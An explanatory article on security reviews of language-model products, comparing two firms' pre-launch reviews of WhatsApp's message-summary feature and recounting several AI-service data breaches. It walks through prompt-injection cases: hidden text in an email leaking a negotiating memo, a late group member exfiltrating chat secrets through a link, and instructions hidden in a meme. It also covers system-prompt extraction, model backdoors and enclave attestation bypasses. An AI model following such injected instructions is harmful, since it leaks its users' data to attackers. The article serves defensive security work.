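# Security reviews of language-model products before release

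## What a release security review examines

A release security review is an examination of a software product, or a new version of one, to decide what the company must fix before release and which risks it will accept. The company's own security staff or hired testers carry it out, and often both do. The practice is older than language models, but it now also has to cover model-backed products, in which a language model reads input and produces text or actions that the rest of the system uses. Examples include customer-service chatbots, coding assistants and programs that sort job applications.

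Reviewers look for vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that let someone do what the product's security rules forbid. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary lists eighteen definitions of *vulnerability*, including one as loose as "the inability to withstand adversity". Several refer to a violation of a system's security policy, which is the useful sense here because it requires the maker to write the rules down first. A breach occurs when someone accesses data or systems without any right to them. A product can have a vulnerability for years without a breach, and a thief with a stolen password can cause a breach even if the product's code has no flaw.

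The model is a small part of what reviewers examine. Red Hat, a business software company, distinguishes the model from the system around it. The model consists of a definition and a large set of numerical weights, which together turn input bytes into output bytes. Red Hat advises analysts to study the whole system because the model alone has few points of entry for attackers.

### One request through a mail assistant

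A hypothetical mail assistant, sold by one company to many others, reads a user's inbox, searches her employer's files and drafts replies for her to edit and send. A purchasing manager asks it to answer Friday's email from the packaging supplier about new prices.

A user's request starts in the client, which is the web page or phone app. An outsider who steals her session token, the data that keeps her logged in, can read whatever she can read. The model's finished draft also returns to the client for display, and if the client treats it as web code instead of plain text, a script inside the draft can run in her browser. The University of Illinois' *Cybersecurity, Large Language Model (LLM) Code Review Discussion Questions*, a list that the university's security team works through when developers ask for a review, includes the case of a script in the model's output.

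The review next examines the application server, the ordinary code that checks who the user is, fetches her mail and keeps each customer's data separate. If the server checks that a customer has logged in but not what that customer may see, the customer can open a stranger's mailbox by changing the account number in a request. The server also holds the keys to the mail system and to the model. Even without these keys, a malicious user can run up the maker's bill by sending thousands of long requests.

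The server then assembles the prompt, the text that it sends to the model. The prompt contains the system prompt (the maker's standing instructions), the manager's request, Friday's email, and perhaps the earlier conversation and some extracts from files. The maker trusts the people behind these pieces to very different degrees. Engineers use the term "trust boundary" for a point where data passes from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one and someone must check it. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives the line between the public internet and a private network as an example. The mail assistant's busiest trust boundary is within the prompt. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* treats prompt assembly itself as a security boundary, because assumptions about whom to trust accumulate there unnoticed.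 The packaging supplier wrote Friday's email, but anyone who knows the manager's address could have sent one like it.

### Why an email can work as an instruction

The model receives the prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words and pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. Instructions have no separate channel, so a sentence from the developer, one from the manager and one from a stranger's email all arrive in the same form. Training only makes the output more or less likely to follow any of them.

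Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is a user who types the text into the product. In indirect prompt injection, the text is in a page, email or file that the model reads, so the attacker doesn't need an account. A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce content its maker has forbidden. NIST (2025) classifies jailbreaks as direct attacks in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. A user may try much the same tricks to extract forbidden content or to misuse a tool.

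David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that comparing the two attacks misleads people about the cure. In SQL injection, which is nearly thirty years old, someone types database commands into, say, a name field on a web form, and the database runs them. Many engineers liken prompt injection to it, as does NIST, because both flaws come from mixing data with instructions. But a programmer can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query, which passes commands and values to the database engine separately, so that the engine never runs a value as a command. A language model has no such distinction to enforce. Developers can mark an incoming email as data, train the model to favour the maker's instructions, or scan for attacks. Each of these can lower the odds that an attack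 succeeds, but none creates a boundary between data and instructions inside the model.

NIST describes the cause and David C describes the remedy, so both can be right, but a reviewer who has to recommend a fix needs David C's point more. He proposes thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In older security writing, a confused deputy is a high-privilege component that a low-privilege attacker tricks into acting on the attacker's behalf.

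In the mail assistant, an attacker might hide a line in Friday's email, in white text on a white background, asking for the highest price the company would accept for packaging. When the manager requests a draft, the model calls the file search, finds the figure in a negotiating memo, and includes it in the third paragraph of the letter. The manager skims the letter and sends it. This is exfiltration, the moving of data out of a system to a place the attacker controls, and here it requires neither a stolen password nor a bug in the ordinary code.

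The model can also leak what is already in its prompt. NIST reports that in some tests, researchers extracted more than 60% of prompts from certain models using only a small set of fixed queries. A reviewer who finds a password in the system prompt should therefore assume users can read it.

### Files, tools, logs and suppliers

The document store holds the employer's files and an index for searching them. If the search runs under one account that can open everything, an insider can get the salary list by asking the assistant for it, even without permission to open the file. An insider can also plant a document with injected text in a shared folder and wait for a colleague's search to retrieve it.

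A tool is a function the model can call, such as sending an email, running code or searching files. The mail assistant has three: search the inbox, search the files and save a draft. For the worst case, David C advises assuming that the attacker has direct access to every tool. ETSI (2025) is a guide from the European telecommunications standards body with worked examples for an imaginary chatbot. In these examples, reviewers list every integration with its permissions and ask a security specialist what harm the system could do with them, including by using them in the wrong order. The usual control is least privilege, which means giving each component only the access its task needs. If a mail assistant can save a draft but not send it, a person has to send the email, and the protection depends on how carefully that person reads the draft.

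Guidance differs on how much detail a system's logs should record. David C wants enough to spot an attacker who is still refining an attack, potentially including the model's full input and output. ETSI advises the chatbot's operators to avoid logging full prompts and responses unless they anonymise them or need them for troubleshooting. Full logs of a mail assistant amount to a second copy of every inbox, readable by any insider with access to the logs, but sparse logs may leave investigators unable to tell which email caused a leak. Reviewers have to decide product by product. Recording every tool call, while keeping full text only briefly and restricting access to it tightly, seems a reasonable start.

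The review also examines outside suppliers. If the product's maker rents the model, the provider receives every prompt, including customers' mail, which a dishonest employee or an intruder there could read. If the maker downloads a model instead, the file may be malicious. According to Red Hat, early open models came in a Python format that could execute commands when loaded, which is why a safer format has since become standard. Even if the file is safe to load, the model may contain backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a chosen phrase sets off. NIST cites research in which backdoors survived further training by the model's new owner.

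### The steps of a review

Reviewers first define the scope by recording the exact code build, model version, system prompt and tools they are examining. For the mail assistant, they would probably exclude the customer's own mail server, and they should record that exclusion because attackers will not limit themselves to the review's scope. ETSI would also include abilities that nobody plans to use. If the model can process images but the product handles only text, reviewers still ask what someone could do by getting an image through to the model.

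The review next examines the threat model, a written account of what the product must protect, from whom, and how an attacker could reach it. Microsoft recommends starting from the things worth protecting and a list of actions the system should never take. For the mail assistant, one such action would be putting text from one customer's files into another customer's draft. Most teams work from a diagram that shows how data flows and where the trust boundaries are. *PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026) describes a student who called a model-generated diagram "pretty good" although it showed no trust boundaries. The paper offers a checklist of eight threats for the parts of a product that interact with the model, and keeps the older STRIDE checklist (spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege) for the whole product.

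Once they have a threat model, reviewers read the design and the code. The University of Illinois team starts by asking the lead developers questions based on the OWASP list, a widely used catalogue of weaknesses in such products. The questions cover what dangerous actions the model can perform, how the system enforces access rules between the model and outside data, and which unauthorised actions the developers test for before each release. Reading the code can reveal a flaw much faster than attacking the product. For example, a reviewer may see in minutes that the file search runs under an account with unrestricted access, while an outside tester without the source code might need days to infer it.

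The review then turns to penetration testing, a time-limited, authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. According to NIST's page on *penetration testing*, testers typically work under specific constraints. ETSI has them take their targets from the threat model. Accredited outsiders test ETSI's chatbot, which accepts PDF uploads, for injection through PDFs and for general application flaws. Because the same input can produce different outputs, one failed attempt is weak evidence that an attack doesn't work. Testers therefore repeat each attack and report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. For example, 3 successes in 200 attempts give a rate of 1.5%.

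Reviewers then rate the severity of each finding, which depends on how the product is used. ETSI rates indirect prompt injection high for an app that helps with recruitment and low for one that summarises internal documents. It ranks risks by impact and likelihood together. Microsoft argues against multiplying the two for products at massive scale, since a behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may still occur thousands of times a day. It advises using impact to set the priority and likelihood to shape the response. A low likelihood is also less reassuring for attacks, because an attacker who fails can usually try again.

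Developers fix an ordinary flaw by correcting the code. Prompt injection has no equivalent repair, so the team changes what the product can do. In one ETSI example, the operators of a hiring chatbot switch off its email function after an attacker abuses it through prompt injection. David C cites a rule from a discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly to the mail assistant, the rule would bar the file search whenever the model reads a stranger's email, but customers are paying for an assistant that can do both together.

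After the fixes, the testers try again. A serious retest includes adaptive attacks, which the testers design or adjust using their knowledge of the defence. Repeating the original attack word for word is not enough, because an attacker can rephrase an injection in endless ways.

Finally, someone decides whether to ship the product, delay it, or ship it with a known weakness. Shipping with a known weakness calls for a risk acceptance, a recorded decision that gives the reason and names the person responsible. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires developers to tell the organisations running a system about threats they could not resolve, and those organisations to tell their users. But Microsoft holds that a team should rethink a feature that it cannot defend without unacceptable harm to the people the feature affects.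 The search for weaknesses may continue after release through a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities.

### What sets off a new review

Changes to code have always prompted reviews. In a model-backed product several other changes can matter as much.

| Change | What could go wrong in the mail assistant | What reviewers repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New code | A new "share draft" button skips the check on who owns the mailbox | Code reading and ordinary tests of the affected parts |
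| New model | An injected email that used to fail now works, with the maker's code unchanged | The full set of injection tests |
| Changed system prompt | An added line about being thorough leads to wider file searches | Injection tests, and a comparison with the old prompt |
| New tool | With a send function, injected text can move data out with no click from the user | Threat model, permissions, tests of tools in combination |
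| New data source | A folder open to contractors lets more people put text into the prompt | Threat model, access rights, tests with planted documents |

The ETSI standard makes some of this binding on those who adopt it. They "shall" redo the threat modelling when a new setting or configuration option brings security risks, and "shall" re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use. The standard only recommends, using "should", that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again, and that they log changes to the system prompt. Its list of defined terms does not include "major", so developers could disagree about whether a one-sentence edit to a system prompt counts. Writing about its own development lifecycle in February 2026, Microsoft acknowledged that model updates and new tools already outpace traditional reviews.

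### Security review and tests for harmful content

Model makers also test whether a model will write abusive text or give dangerous advice, and whether it has capabilities, such as help with building weapons, that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. These tests cover different failures from a security review. NIST lists "misuse enablement", getting round the owner's restrictions on use, separately from attackers' other goals of disrupting a service, corrupting its results and compromising privacy. If a user jailbreaks the mail assistant into writing instructions for a bomb, the maker has a real problem, but no mail has leaked. If an outsider's email makes the assistant reveal a negotiating memo, a test for harmful text may not catch the leak, because the wording of the draft may be harmless.

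The line between safety and security testing is partly a convention. Shostack puts bias and hallucination on the same checklist as prompt injection, and Red Hat calls prompt injection a safety issue in the model that can cause a security vulnerability in the system. Treating them separately still makes sense because the tests often need different specialists and lead to different fixes.

### Where practitioners part

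People who agree on all these steps still disagree about where most of the risk lies. Some place it in ordinary software, such as the login checks, access rights and stored keys that any web product has. Others place it in the model, and work on training it to resist attacks and measuring how well it does. Still others assume that someone will fool the model, and care most about what the product then allows the model to do.

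Several open questions contribute to the disagreement. It is unclear which weaknesses actually lead to breaches, what a passed test proves about a model whose behaviour varies from run to run, and whether a review at release is enough for a product that keeps changing. It is also unsettled which findings count as vulnerabilities that somebody has a duty to fix.

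## Two published reviews of one product before its launch

Companies seldom publish the reports of their release security reviews, because the reports list the product's weaknesses. Meta made an exception for a WhatsApp feature that summarises unread messages. It hired two security firms, NCC Group and Trail of Bits, to review the feature separately in the first half of 2025, before launch. NCC Group's report is *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025), and Trail of Bits' is *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025). Meta paid for both, and both came out after it had fixed the worst problems, so they are not a random sample of such reviews. But the two teams examined much the same code within months of each other, so readers can compare what each one found.

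WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so only the people in a chat can read them. Because the summarising model needs readable text and is too large to run on a phone, private messages have to leave the phone. Meta promised that nobody, including its own staff, could read them on the way. The reviewers therefore had to treat their client as a likely attacker, and most of the threat scenarios in the Trail of Bits report start with a Meta engineer.

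### How a summary reaches the phone

The user taps a button to request a summary of one batch of messages. The app packages the text with the senders' display names and, on Android, the captions of pictures and videos, but not the pictures themselves.

The phone then needs a token, which shows that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp user and lets Meta limit how many requests each phone makes. Meta can identify the user when its server issues the token, but the phone disguises the token mathematically before the server signs it, so Meta can later check that the token is valid without learning whose it is.

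The phone sends its request through a relay run by Fastly, a company that operates internet delivery servers. Fastly sees the phone's network address but cannot read the encrypted request, which it forwards to a gateway at Meta without the address. This keeps a Meta insider from picking out one person's requests and steering them to a sabotaged machine, as long as Fastly and Meta don't pool their records.

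An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), is at the far end. It is a part of a computer that the hardware protects from the rest of the machine. Each enclave here is a whole virtual machine on an AMD server processor. Normally the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines on a host computer, can read everything in their memory. AMD's processor encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives, so even an engineer with full control of the host should see only scrambled data.

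The phone can't look inside the enclave, so it relies on attestation, a signed measurement of the code running there. It works in four steps:

1. When the enclave starts, a small security processor on the chip computes a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software at all.
2. The security processor signs a report that contains this hash and a fingerprint of the encryption key the enclave will use. A certificate from AMD confirms that the signature comes from a genuine AMD chip.
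3. The phone checks the signature and the certificate. It also checks that Cloudflare, another internet infrastructure company, has signed the same hash for a public record of approved software.
4. If a check fails, the app closes the connection before sending any messages.

Attestation ties the code to a public record, so that outside researchers have a chance of finding anything malicious in it, but it does not show that the code is harmless.

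The first enclave, the orchestrator, forwards the messages to a second enclave, which runs the summarising model, an openly available Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters. The draft summary goes to a third enclave, where a private Meta model checks that it meets the company's standards. The orchestrator checks the attestations of the second and third enclaves. The summary then returns to the phone encrypted. Meta says the service does not keep the messages.

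### What the two firms examined

NCC Group's specialists in cryptography, hardware and AI spent 115 person-days on the review. They modelled the threats and reviewed the relay protocol, the attested connections, the proofs from Cloudflare, the configuration of the enclaves and graphics processors, the orchestrator and model-serving software, the logs, the containers, and a modified bootloader. They also assessed the choice of models and the system prompts. They mostly read source code, but also did some testing in development environments, and retested Meta's fixes at the end.

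Meta had also written down seven assurances for the team to evaluate. Having the promises in writing gave the reviewers something definite to test.

| What Meta wanted to promise | What Bakos Lang and colleagues concluded |
|---|---|
| Only the user can start a summary | The code of both apps confirms it |
| Nobody else can read the messages, including Meta's administrators | The software keeps them private; hardware attacks are infeasible if the public logs include device identities; message sizes can still give something away |
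| The service keeps nothing, and a later break-in reveals no past messages | The back-end systems confirm it |
| Nobody can target one user without attacking the whole service | True if Meta does not collude with Fastly or Cloudflare |
| Nobody can use the messages for another purpose | The team found no way round this in the code |
| Any departure from the guarantees stops the flow of data | This depends mainly on AMD and NVIDIA technology with an imperfect record |
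| Outside researchers can verify the guarantees | Full verification would need open source code, and some of the code is closed |

Several of these conclusions depend on conditions outside the code. Fastly and Cloudflare have contracts with Meta, not with WhatsApp's users. Bakos Lang and colleagues note that the threat to the two companies' reputations is ultimately what protects users from collusion.

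Trail of Bits put in about half as much effort. Between 3 and 28 February 2025, six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on the review: two weeks on the design, six on the infrastructure and four on the application code. They concentrated on attacks by insiders with physical access to the servers. Besides reading code, they ran the enclaves under modified hypervisors and tested the boundary between host and enclave with large amounts of automatically generated input. The published review of Google's Private AI Compute, a service comparable to Meta's, was similar in size, taking ten consultants 100 person-days.

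NCC Group reported 21 findings and rated 3 medium, 14 low and 4 informational. By the end of its review, Meta had fixed 16, had not yet fixed 1, and had accepted the risk of the other 4. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues: 8 high severity, 4 medium, 4 low and 12 informational. Meta resolved 16, partly resolved 4, and left 8 open, giving reasons.

### Flaws in the checks

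Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* describes four of the high-severity issues. All four were gaps in attestation, and none involved the model.

The first problem involved settings that the enclave loaded after the measurement, which therefore did not cover them. When an enclave started, it copied configuration files from a disk image supplied by the host. One file set environment variables, named values that programs read when they start. An insider could have added a variable called LD_PRELOAD, which tells Linux to load chosen code into a program before anything else. Hess and colleagues also worked out how to get the malicious code inside. The enclave copied every file with a name ending in ".json" from a certain folder without checking its contents, so the attacker could call the program "evil.json". The program would have run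 with full privileges and could have copied out messages while the attestation remained valid. Meta now restricts the variables to harmless characters and checks for dangerous names such as LD_PRELOAD.

NCC Group had traced the same file through the build scripts, noticed that the measurement didn't cover it, and reported that someone could change network addresses and port numbers undetected. It rated the problem low severity. Trail of Bits rated it high because it saw a way to run code. If Meta had hired only NCC Group, it would probably still have fixed the problem, because NCC Group recommended bringing the whole configuration under attestation. But Meta would have thought the problem minor, and a busier company might have put off the fix.

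The second gap involved the tables that the hypervisor gives a virtual machine at startup to describe its hardware. The measurement didn't include those either. A false table could define an imaginary device with access to the enclave's memory. The Trail of Bits team built one and used it to write a test value to an address of their choosing. Meta replaced the bootloader with one that verifies the tables, so tampering now changes the measurement.

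The third gap allowed replay. The signed report contained nothing unique to the current connection, so an attacker who extracted an enclave's private key once could keep presenting the old report with it. Hess and colleagues describe insiders who buy an ordinary AMD processor, run the genuine WhatsApp software on it away from Meta's data centres, and extract the key by tampering with the processor's memory. They then set up an impostor server inside Meta's network and can read the messages from every phone that connects to it. The fix requires the signed report to include a random number that the phone already sends at the start of each connection, so a report from an earlier session no longer matches. NCC Group found part of the same problem. The enclave made a new key every five minutes, but each key's certificate lasted a year. Meta cut the certificate's lifetime to ten minutes.

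In the fourth, the phone app read the AMD firmware's version number from the attestation report, which the firmware itself fills in. The app required a minimum version because old firmware has known vulnerabilities, but compromised old firmware could report a newer version. The app now requires the number to match the one in AMD's certificate, which the firmware can't forge.

Both firms also found that Meta could have bypassed the relay's protection. The phone encrypts each request with the public key of Meta's gateway, which the app used to fetch from Meta. Meta could have given one user a unique key and then recognised that user's requests, whatever Fastly removed from them. Fastly now distributes the key, and the app checks a signature on it.

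Some checks detected problems but did not stop the software from running. Bakos Lang and colleagues found that if a server supplied no Cloudflare proof, the app noted its absence and continued. Hess and colleagues altered a file that the enclave was supposed to verify. The verification program reported an error, but the main service started anyway. Ordinary tests tend to miss this kind of mistake because they use valid input. Trail of Bits thinks negative testing, in which testers deliberately supply bad input or make a component misbehave, could have caught many of the issues it found.

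### How the 49 findings divide

The firms use similar categories, so their findings can go in one table.

| Type of finding | NCC Group | Trail of Bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 7 | 11 | 18 |
| Data validation | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Access controls | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Data exposure | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Configuration | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Logging | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Patching | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Authentication | 1 | 0 | 1 |
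| Testing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Other | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 21 | 28 | 49 |

About seven flaws appear in both reports, so there are closer to 42 separate ones. The categories are also rough, since NCC Group filed the unmeasured settings under access controls and Trail of Bits filed them under data validation.

The severity ratings are even harder to combine. NCC Group includes the difficulty of an attack in its overall rating, so it rated the firmware flaw, which had high impact but low exploitability, as low. Trail of Bits reports difficulty separately and rated the same flaw as high severity and high difficulty. This difference in method doesn't explain every disagreement. Cloudflare's approvals of old software never expired, so an insider could have kept running a version with known holes. NCC Group counted this among its three most serious findings, while Trail of Bits rated it informational.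 Meta then made approvals expire after 90 days. Both firms accepted this rather loose repair as a fix, although Bakos Lang and colleagues had mentioned that about a week is common for similar certificates, and Hess and colleagues had suggested 24 hours.

Counted broadly, five of the 49 findings relate to the language model or the software and data around it. Only one, a prompt injection, concerns the model's tendency to follow instructions in what it reads. Three more from Trail of Bits concern the surrounding software and data. The servers loaded model files in the Python format that can run commands, the length of a summary could reveal something about the messages, and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, might leak information through its pattern of memory use. The fifth is NCC Group's own report of the leak through message length.

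The two reviews are decent evidence that a product built on a model can have mostly ordinary flaws, but the proportion is not a reliable guide to other products. Meta asked the firms about privacy from insiders, so they concentrated on cryptography and enclaves. Trail of Bits excluded prompt injection by users to bypass guardrails or reveal system prompts. The model in this product can only write a summary, whereas a mail assistant's model can search files.

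### Why the reviewers worried little about prompt injection

NCC Group considered prompt injection and started by assuming that it works, as David C later did. Bakos Lang and colleagues asked what a manipulated model could do in this product. The model had no access to sensitive functions, so the worst result was a wrong summary. They added that an attacker would have to post the injected text in the chat, where other people would probably notice it. The reviewers concluded that prompt injection was not a serious risk to the service.

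Their one finding on the subject shows how much this argument depends on details outside the model. Someone who joins a WhatsApp group late can't read the earlier messages, but when an existing member requests a summary, the app may send the model both those messages and the newcomer's. The newcomer could post a message instructing the model to include a link in the summary, with secrets from the earlier conversation in its address. If the member clicked the link, their phone would send those secrets to the newcomer's server. The attack didn't require the model to have any tools, because the app turned the model's text into a clickable link.

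The team rated the finding's impact high and its exploitability low, which gave a low overall risk. They recommended displaying summaries only as plain text. Meta turned off link detection in summaries on Android and iOS, and NCC Group marked the finding fixed on 22 April 2025. Without clickable links, the claim that the worst outcome is a wrong summary is much more convincing. A wrong summary can still do harm if it misreports what a friend or colleague wrote, but it doesn't reveal the chat to a stranger.

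The argument would also weaken if the model could read images. Bakos Lang and colleagues describe an attacker who hides instructions in a meme and gets an unwitting person to forward it to a group. The attacker would not need to belong to the group, and nobody in it would see anything odd. The reviewers raised this as a risk for future updates because the version they reviewed sent only text.

The injected text could come from Meta too, for example through a secret change to the system prompt. NCC Group dismissed this because the public log contains hashes of the prompts and models, which would reveal a change. Trail of Bits found that those hashes covered the files' contents but not their names. An insider could therefore publish a harmless-looking set of files and then rename them to make the enclave use one file in place of another. The firm rated the issue low. Its summary describes the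 issue as resolved, but its table of fixes lists it as unresolved, with Meta's explanation that internal code review and access controls make the attack less feasible.

### What remained open, and what nobody checked

For most of the risks it accepted, Meta judged that another layer of protection was enough. For example, NCC Group found that the enclave stored its private key in readable form, and Meta answered that the key was short-lived and existed only in memory. Both firms recommended padding messages to disguise their length. Meta declined for the time being, arguing that a sophisticated attack would reveal very little about people the attacker couldn't identify.

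Meta left eight issues in the Trail of Bits report unresolved. Some would be hard for any company to fix quickly, such as protecting today's traffic from future quantum computers. Another looks more awkward for a service that promises to hide messages from Meta. Hess and colleagues found that when certain errors occurred, the Android app could log the enclave's response, which might contain sensitive data, and that authorised Meta engineers could read such logs. Trail of Bits rated the issue low severity, and Meta replied that it relies on code review and on collecting as little data as possible. The enclave's protections end once the response reaches the phone, so an ordinary logging mistake there could expose the response to Meta's engineers.

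The most serious issue still partly open is that the phone could confirm it was talking to a genuine AMD processor, but not that the processor belonged to Meta. Researchers have extracted signing keys from some AMD chips, and Hess and colleagues report that such keys are freely available online. Trail of Bits rated this issue high severity. NCC Group rated its version low, and it is the only finding the firm listed as not fixed. Meta has since begun publishing the identities of its authorised machines in an external log and considers this sufficient, but Trail of Bits counts the issue as only partly resolved.

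Both firms stated what they had left out. Neither reviewed the systems of Fastly, Cloudflare, AMD or NVIDIA, although nearly every assurance depends on at least one of them. NCC Group excluded the many outside software packages the code uses and did not consider supply-chain attacks in depth. Trail of Bits attempted no physical tampering and did not fully analyse the open-source software that runs the Llama model. Both firms had limited time, and Bakos Lang and colleagues add that no such review could be exhaustive even with more.

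The code was also changing during the reviews. NCC Group worked from a snapshot taken at the start and warned that the launched version might differ. NCC Group reported that the libraries in the model-serving software lacked standard protections against memory attacks, and by the retest Meta had replaced that software with vLLM, a widely used open-source program. Meta was also moving its applications into containers inside the enclaves, which NCC Group accepted as the fix for a service that had been running with full privileges. Trail of Bits, which had seen only a design document for the containers, advised that they would not stop every escape and that an application that escaped might be able to falsify the attestation reports.

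## The view that most of the risk is ordinary software risk

In the two WhatsApp reviews, 44 of the 49 findings were unrelated to the language model. Many security engineers would expect this because they see a model-backed product as first of all software. They think whoever steals its data will most likely use a flaw that could occur in any web service.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) took this position early. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* (2023), Christine Lai and Jonathan Spring wrote for the agency that "AI is a type of software system". They wanted developers to apply existing practices for designing, testing, deploying and patching software, and to build protections in so that customers don't have to add them. Red Hat's advice to analyse the whole system follows the same reasoning.

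Microsoft's red team, the staff who attack the company's own products to find weaknesses, came to a similar view through practice. In *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) blame many weaknesses on outdated components, poor error handling, passwords in source code and missing checks on input and output. One AI video-processing service they examined ran an old version of FFmpeg, a free program for handling video files. An attacker could upload a crafted video that made the server send requests to internal systems, and changing the model would not have removed that flaw. But the team's stated lesson is that language models "amplify existing security risks and introduce new ones", so Microsoft supports only part of the view.

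One argument for checking ordinary software first is that attackers can exploit its flaws more reliably. An injected email may work on one attempt and fail on the next, whereas a storage folder left open to everyone can be read every time. Ordinary flaws can also expose many customers at once, because caches, databases and storage accounts hold everybody's data, while an injection into an assistant with sensible permissions can reach only what the current user can access. Developers also know how to repair ordinary flaws and can confirm a repair with a test that gives the same result on every run. A reviewer with two weeks will probably prevent more harm by checking who can open the storage than by trying another hundred phrasings of an injection.

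### Data that reached the wrong account

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their own chat history. In *March 20 ChatGPT outage* (2023), OpenAI traced the fault to its server's use of a cache, a fast temporary store that saves the server from querying the main database on every request. The server reached the cache over a pool of shared connections, using the open-source library redis-py. Each connection behaved like two queues, one for requests and one for answers, with answers matched to requests by order. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, the answer stayed in the queue, and the next request on that connection could receive it.

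Most of these mix-ups produced an error because the leftover answer was the wrong kind of data, but occasionally it was the right kind, and the server treated it as belonging to the second person. A change OpenAI made to its server at 1 a.m. Pacific time that day caused a spike in cancelled requests. OpenAI calculated that strangers might have seen payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. The details included names, email and payment addresses, and the expiry date and last four digits of a card. The first message of a new conversation might also have appeared in someone else's history.

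OpenAI took ChatGPT offline, fixed the bug, and added a check that data from the cache belongs to the user who asked for it. If that check had been there from the start, it would have prevented the leak even with the bug in the library, because the server would have rejected any record with the wrong owner. Testers could look for this kind of failure by running two accounts under heavy load, cancelling requests at random, and searching each account's responses for the other's data.

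A different kind of separation failed in ChatGPT in September 2026. ChatGPT can run code for its users in containers, which are closed-off environments on a server, and one account's code should not be able to affect another account. But the containers shared a package server, which supplies software libraries, and an attacker could use it to reach another account and hijack the user's session (Ofonagoro, 2026, *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim's Session*).

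A package server is easy to overlook in a design review because its job is only to hand out libraries. But if it also stores what containers send it, one customer can use it to pass data to another customer's container. Isolating each container more strongly doesn't prevent this. Reviewers need to list every service that two customers' containers can both reach and check whether anything written from one account is readable from the other. The maker can then make the shared server read-only for containers or give each account its own.

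### Open storage at 302.ai

302.ai gives its customers access to models from several other companies, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In October 2026, researchers at the news site Cybernews found that anyone on the internet could open one of its storage folders on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) reports that the folder held 17.6 million files. Images, video and audio made up most of the volume, but the folder also held more than 144,000 chat logs with prompts, answers and timestamps, and over 26,000 archives of conversations and their attachments. Some users had typed in their home addresses and dates of birth.

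Cybernews couldn't determine why the bucket was open but thought it was probably an accident. The data went offline after its researchers contacted 302.ai. They found no sign that criminals had copied it, but outside researchers would have little way to tell who else had downloaded the files.

The control here is to deny public access by default and run an automatic check that raises an alarm when somebody changes the setting, an idea that is decades old. A penetration test of the chatbot alone could miss the problem, because the chatbot would work normally. Shorter retention would also have reduced the damage. If a company deletes conversations after 30 days, a misconfigured bucket will contain a month of chats instead of several years.

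The mistake harmed businesses as well as individuals. Among the logs, Cybernews found conversations from a sex doll manufacturer's customer-support chatbot. The manufacturer's customers had probably never heard of 302.ai. A security review of the manufacturer's website would have found the bucket only if the reviewers had followed the data to the supplier.

### A breach at a supplier: Fireworks AI and Notion

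Fireworks AI runs open models for other companies. On 6 October 2026 it discovered an outsider using its internal credentials. The security engineer Marc David (2026) points out in *Fireworks AI Breach* that Fireworks hasn't explained how the intruder got them. According to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, investigators attributed the attack to a known criminal group that works for money. The group took billing information and the keys and tokens that programs use to log in to other services. On 24 October the attackers also reached Fireworks's development machines through a cloud provider that hosted them, and more customer data leaked.

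Notion, which makes software for shared notes and documents, was one of the affected customers. It used Fireworks to run open models inside its product and to classify chats for a feature called Insights, which shows administrators how their staff use AI. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) gives this timeline:

- On 2 November, Fireworks told Notion that attackers had accessed a small dataset. Notion checked it and found only synthetic test data.
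- By the morning of 3 November, Notion had disconnected its systems from Fireworks, and on 4 November it deleted its data there.
- On 6 November, Fireworks warned that the attackers might have reached customer data too.
- On 8 November, Fireworks confirmed the final dataset, which included real chat transcripts. Notion contacted the affected customers the next day.

The breach involved fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. Most of the transcripts were not labelled with their author or workspace, and Notion says they contained no results from the assistant's tools. But the text of an unlabelled chat can still identify people. A pasted contract, for example, usually includes the names of the parties. Gonzales (2026) reported in *Notion Breach Fallout* that by 17 November Notion had disclosed that the stolen data also contained keys to other companies' services.

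Fireworks had agreed in its contract to keep none of Notion's data. KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026) quotes Notion as finding during its investigation that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used". Fireworks stated in its own update that its inference service retains no data by default and was unaffected. The two statements are hard to reconcile without knowing which endpoints and settings Notion used. Either way, Notion had relied on a commitment it apparently could not verify.

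Fireworks responded by replacing credentials, removing excess privileges, isolating networks and restricting access to storage, according to 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*. Notion switched off Insights and stopped using Fireworks to run models. Notion's customers' chats could leak without any failure of its own servers, so sending Fireworks less data would have helped most. Notion could have classified the chats on its own machines, or removed names and keys before sending them. A regular inventory of the data Fireworks held might also have revealed the broken promise before the theft.

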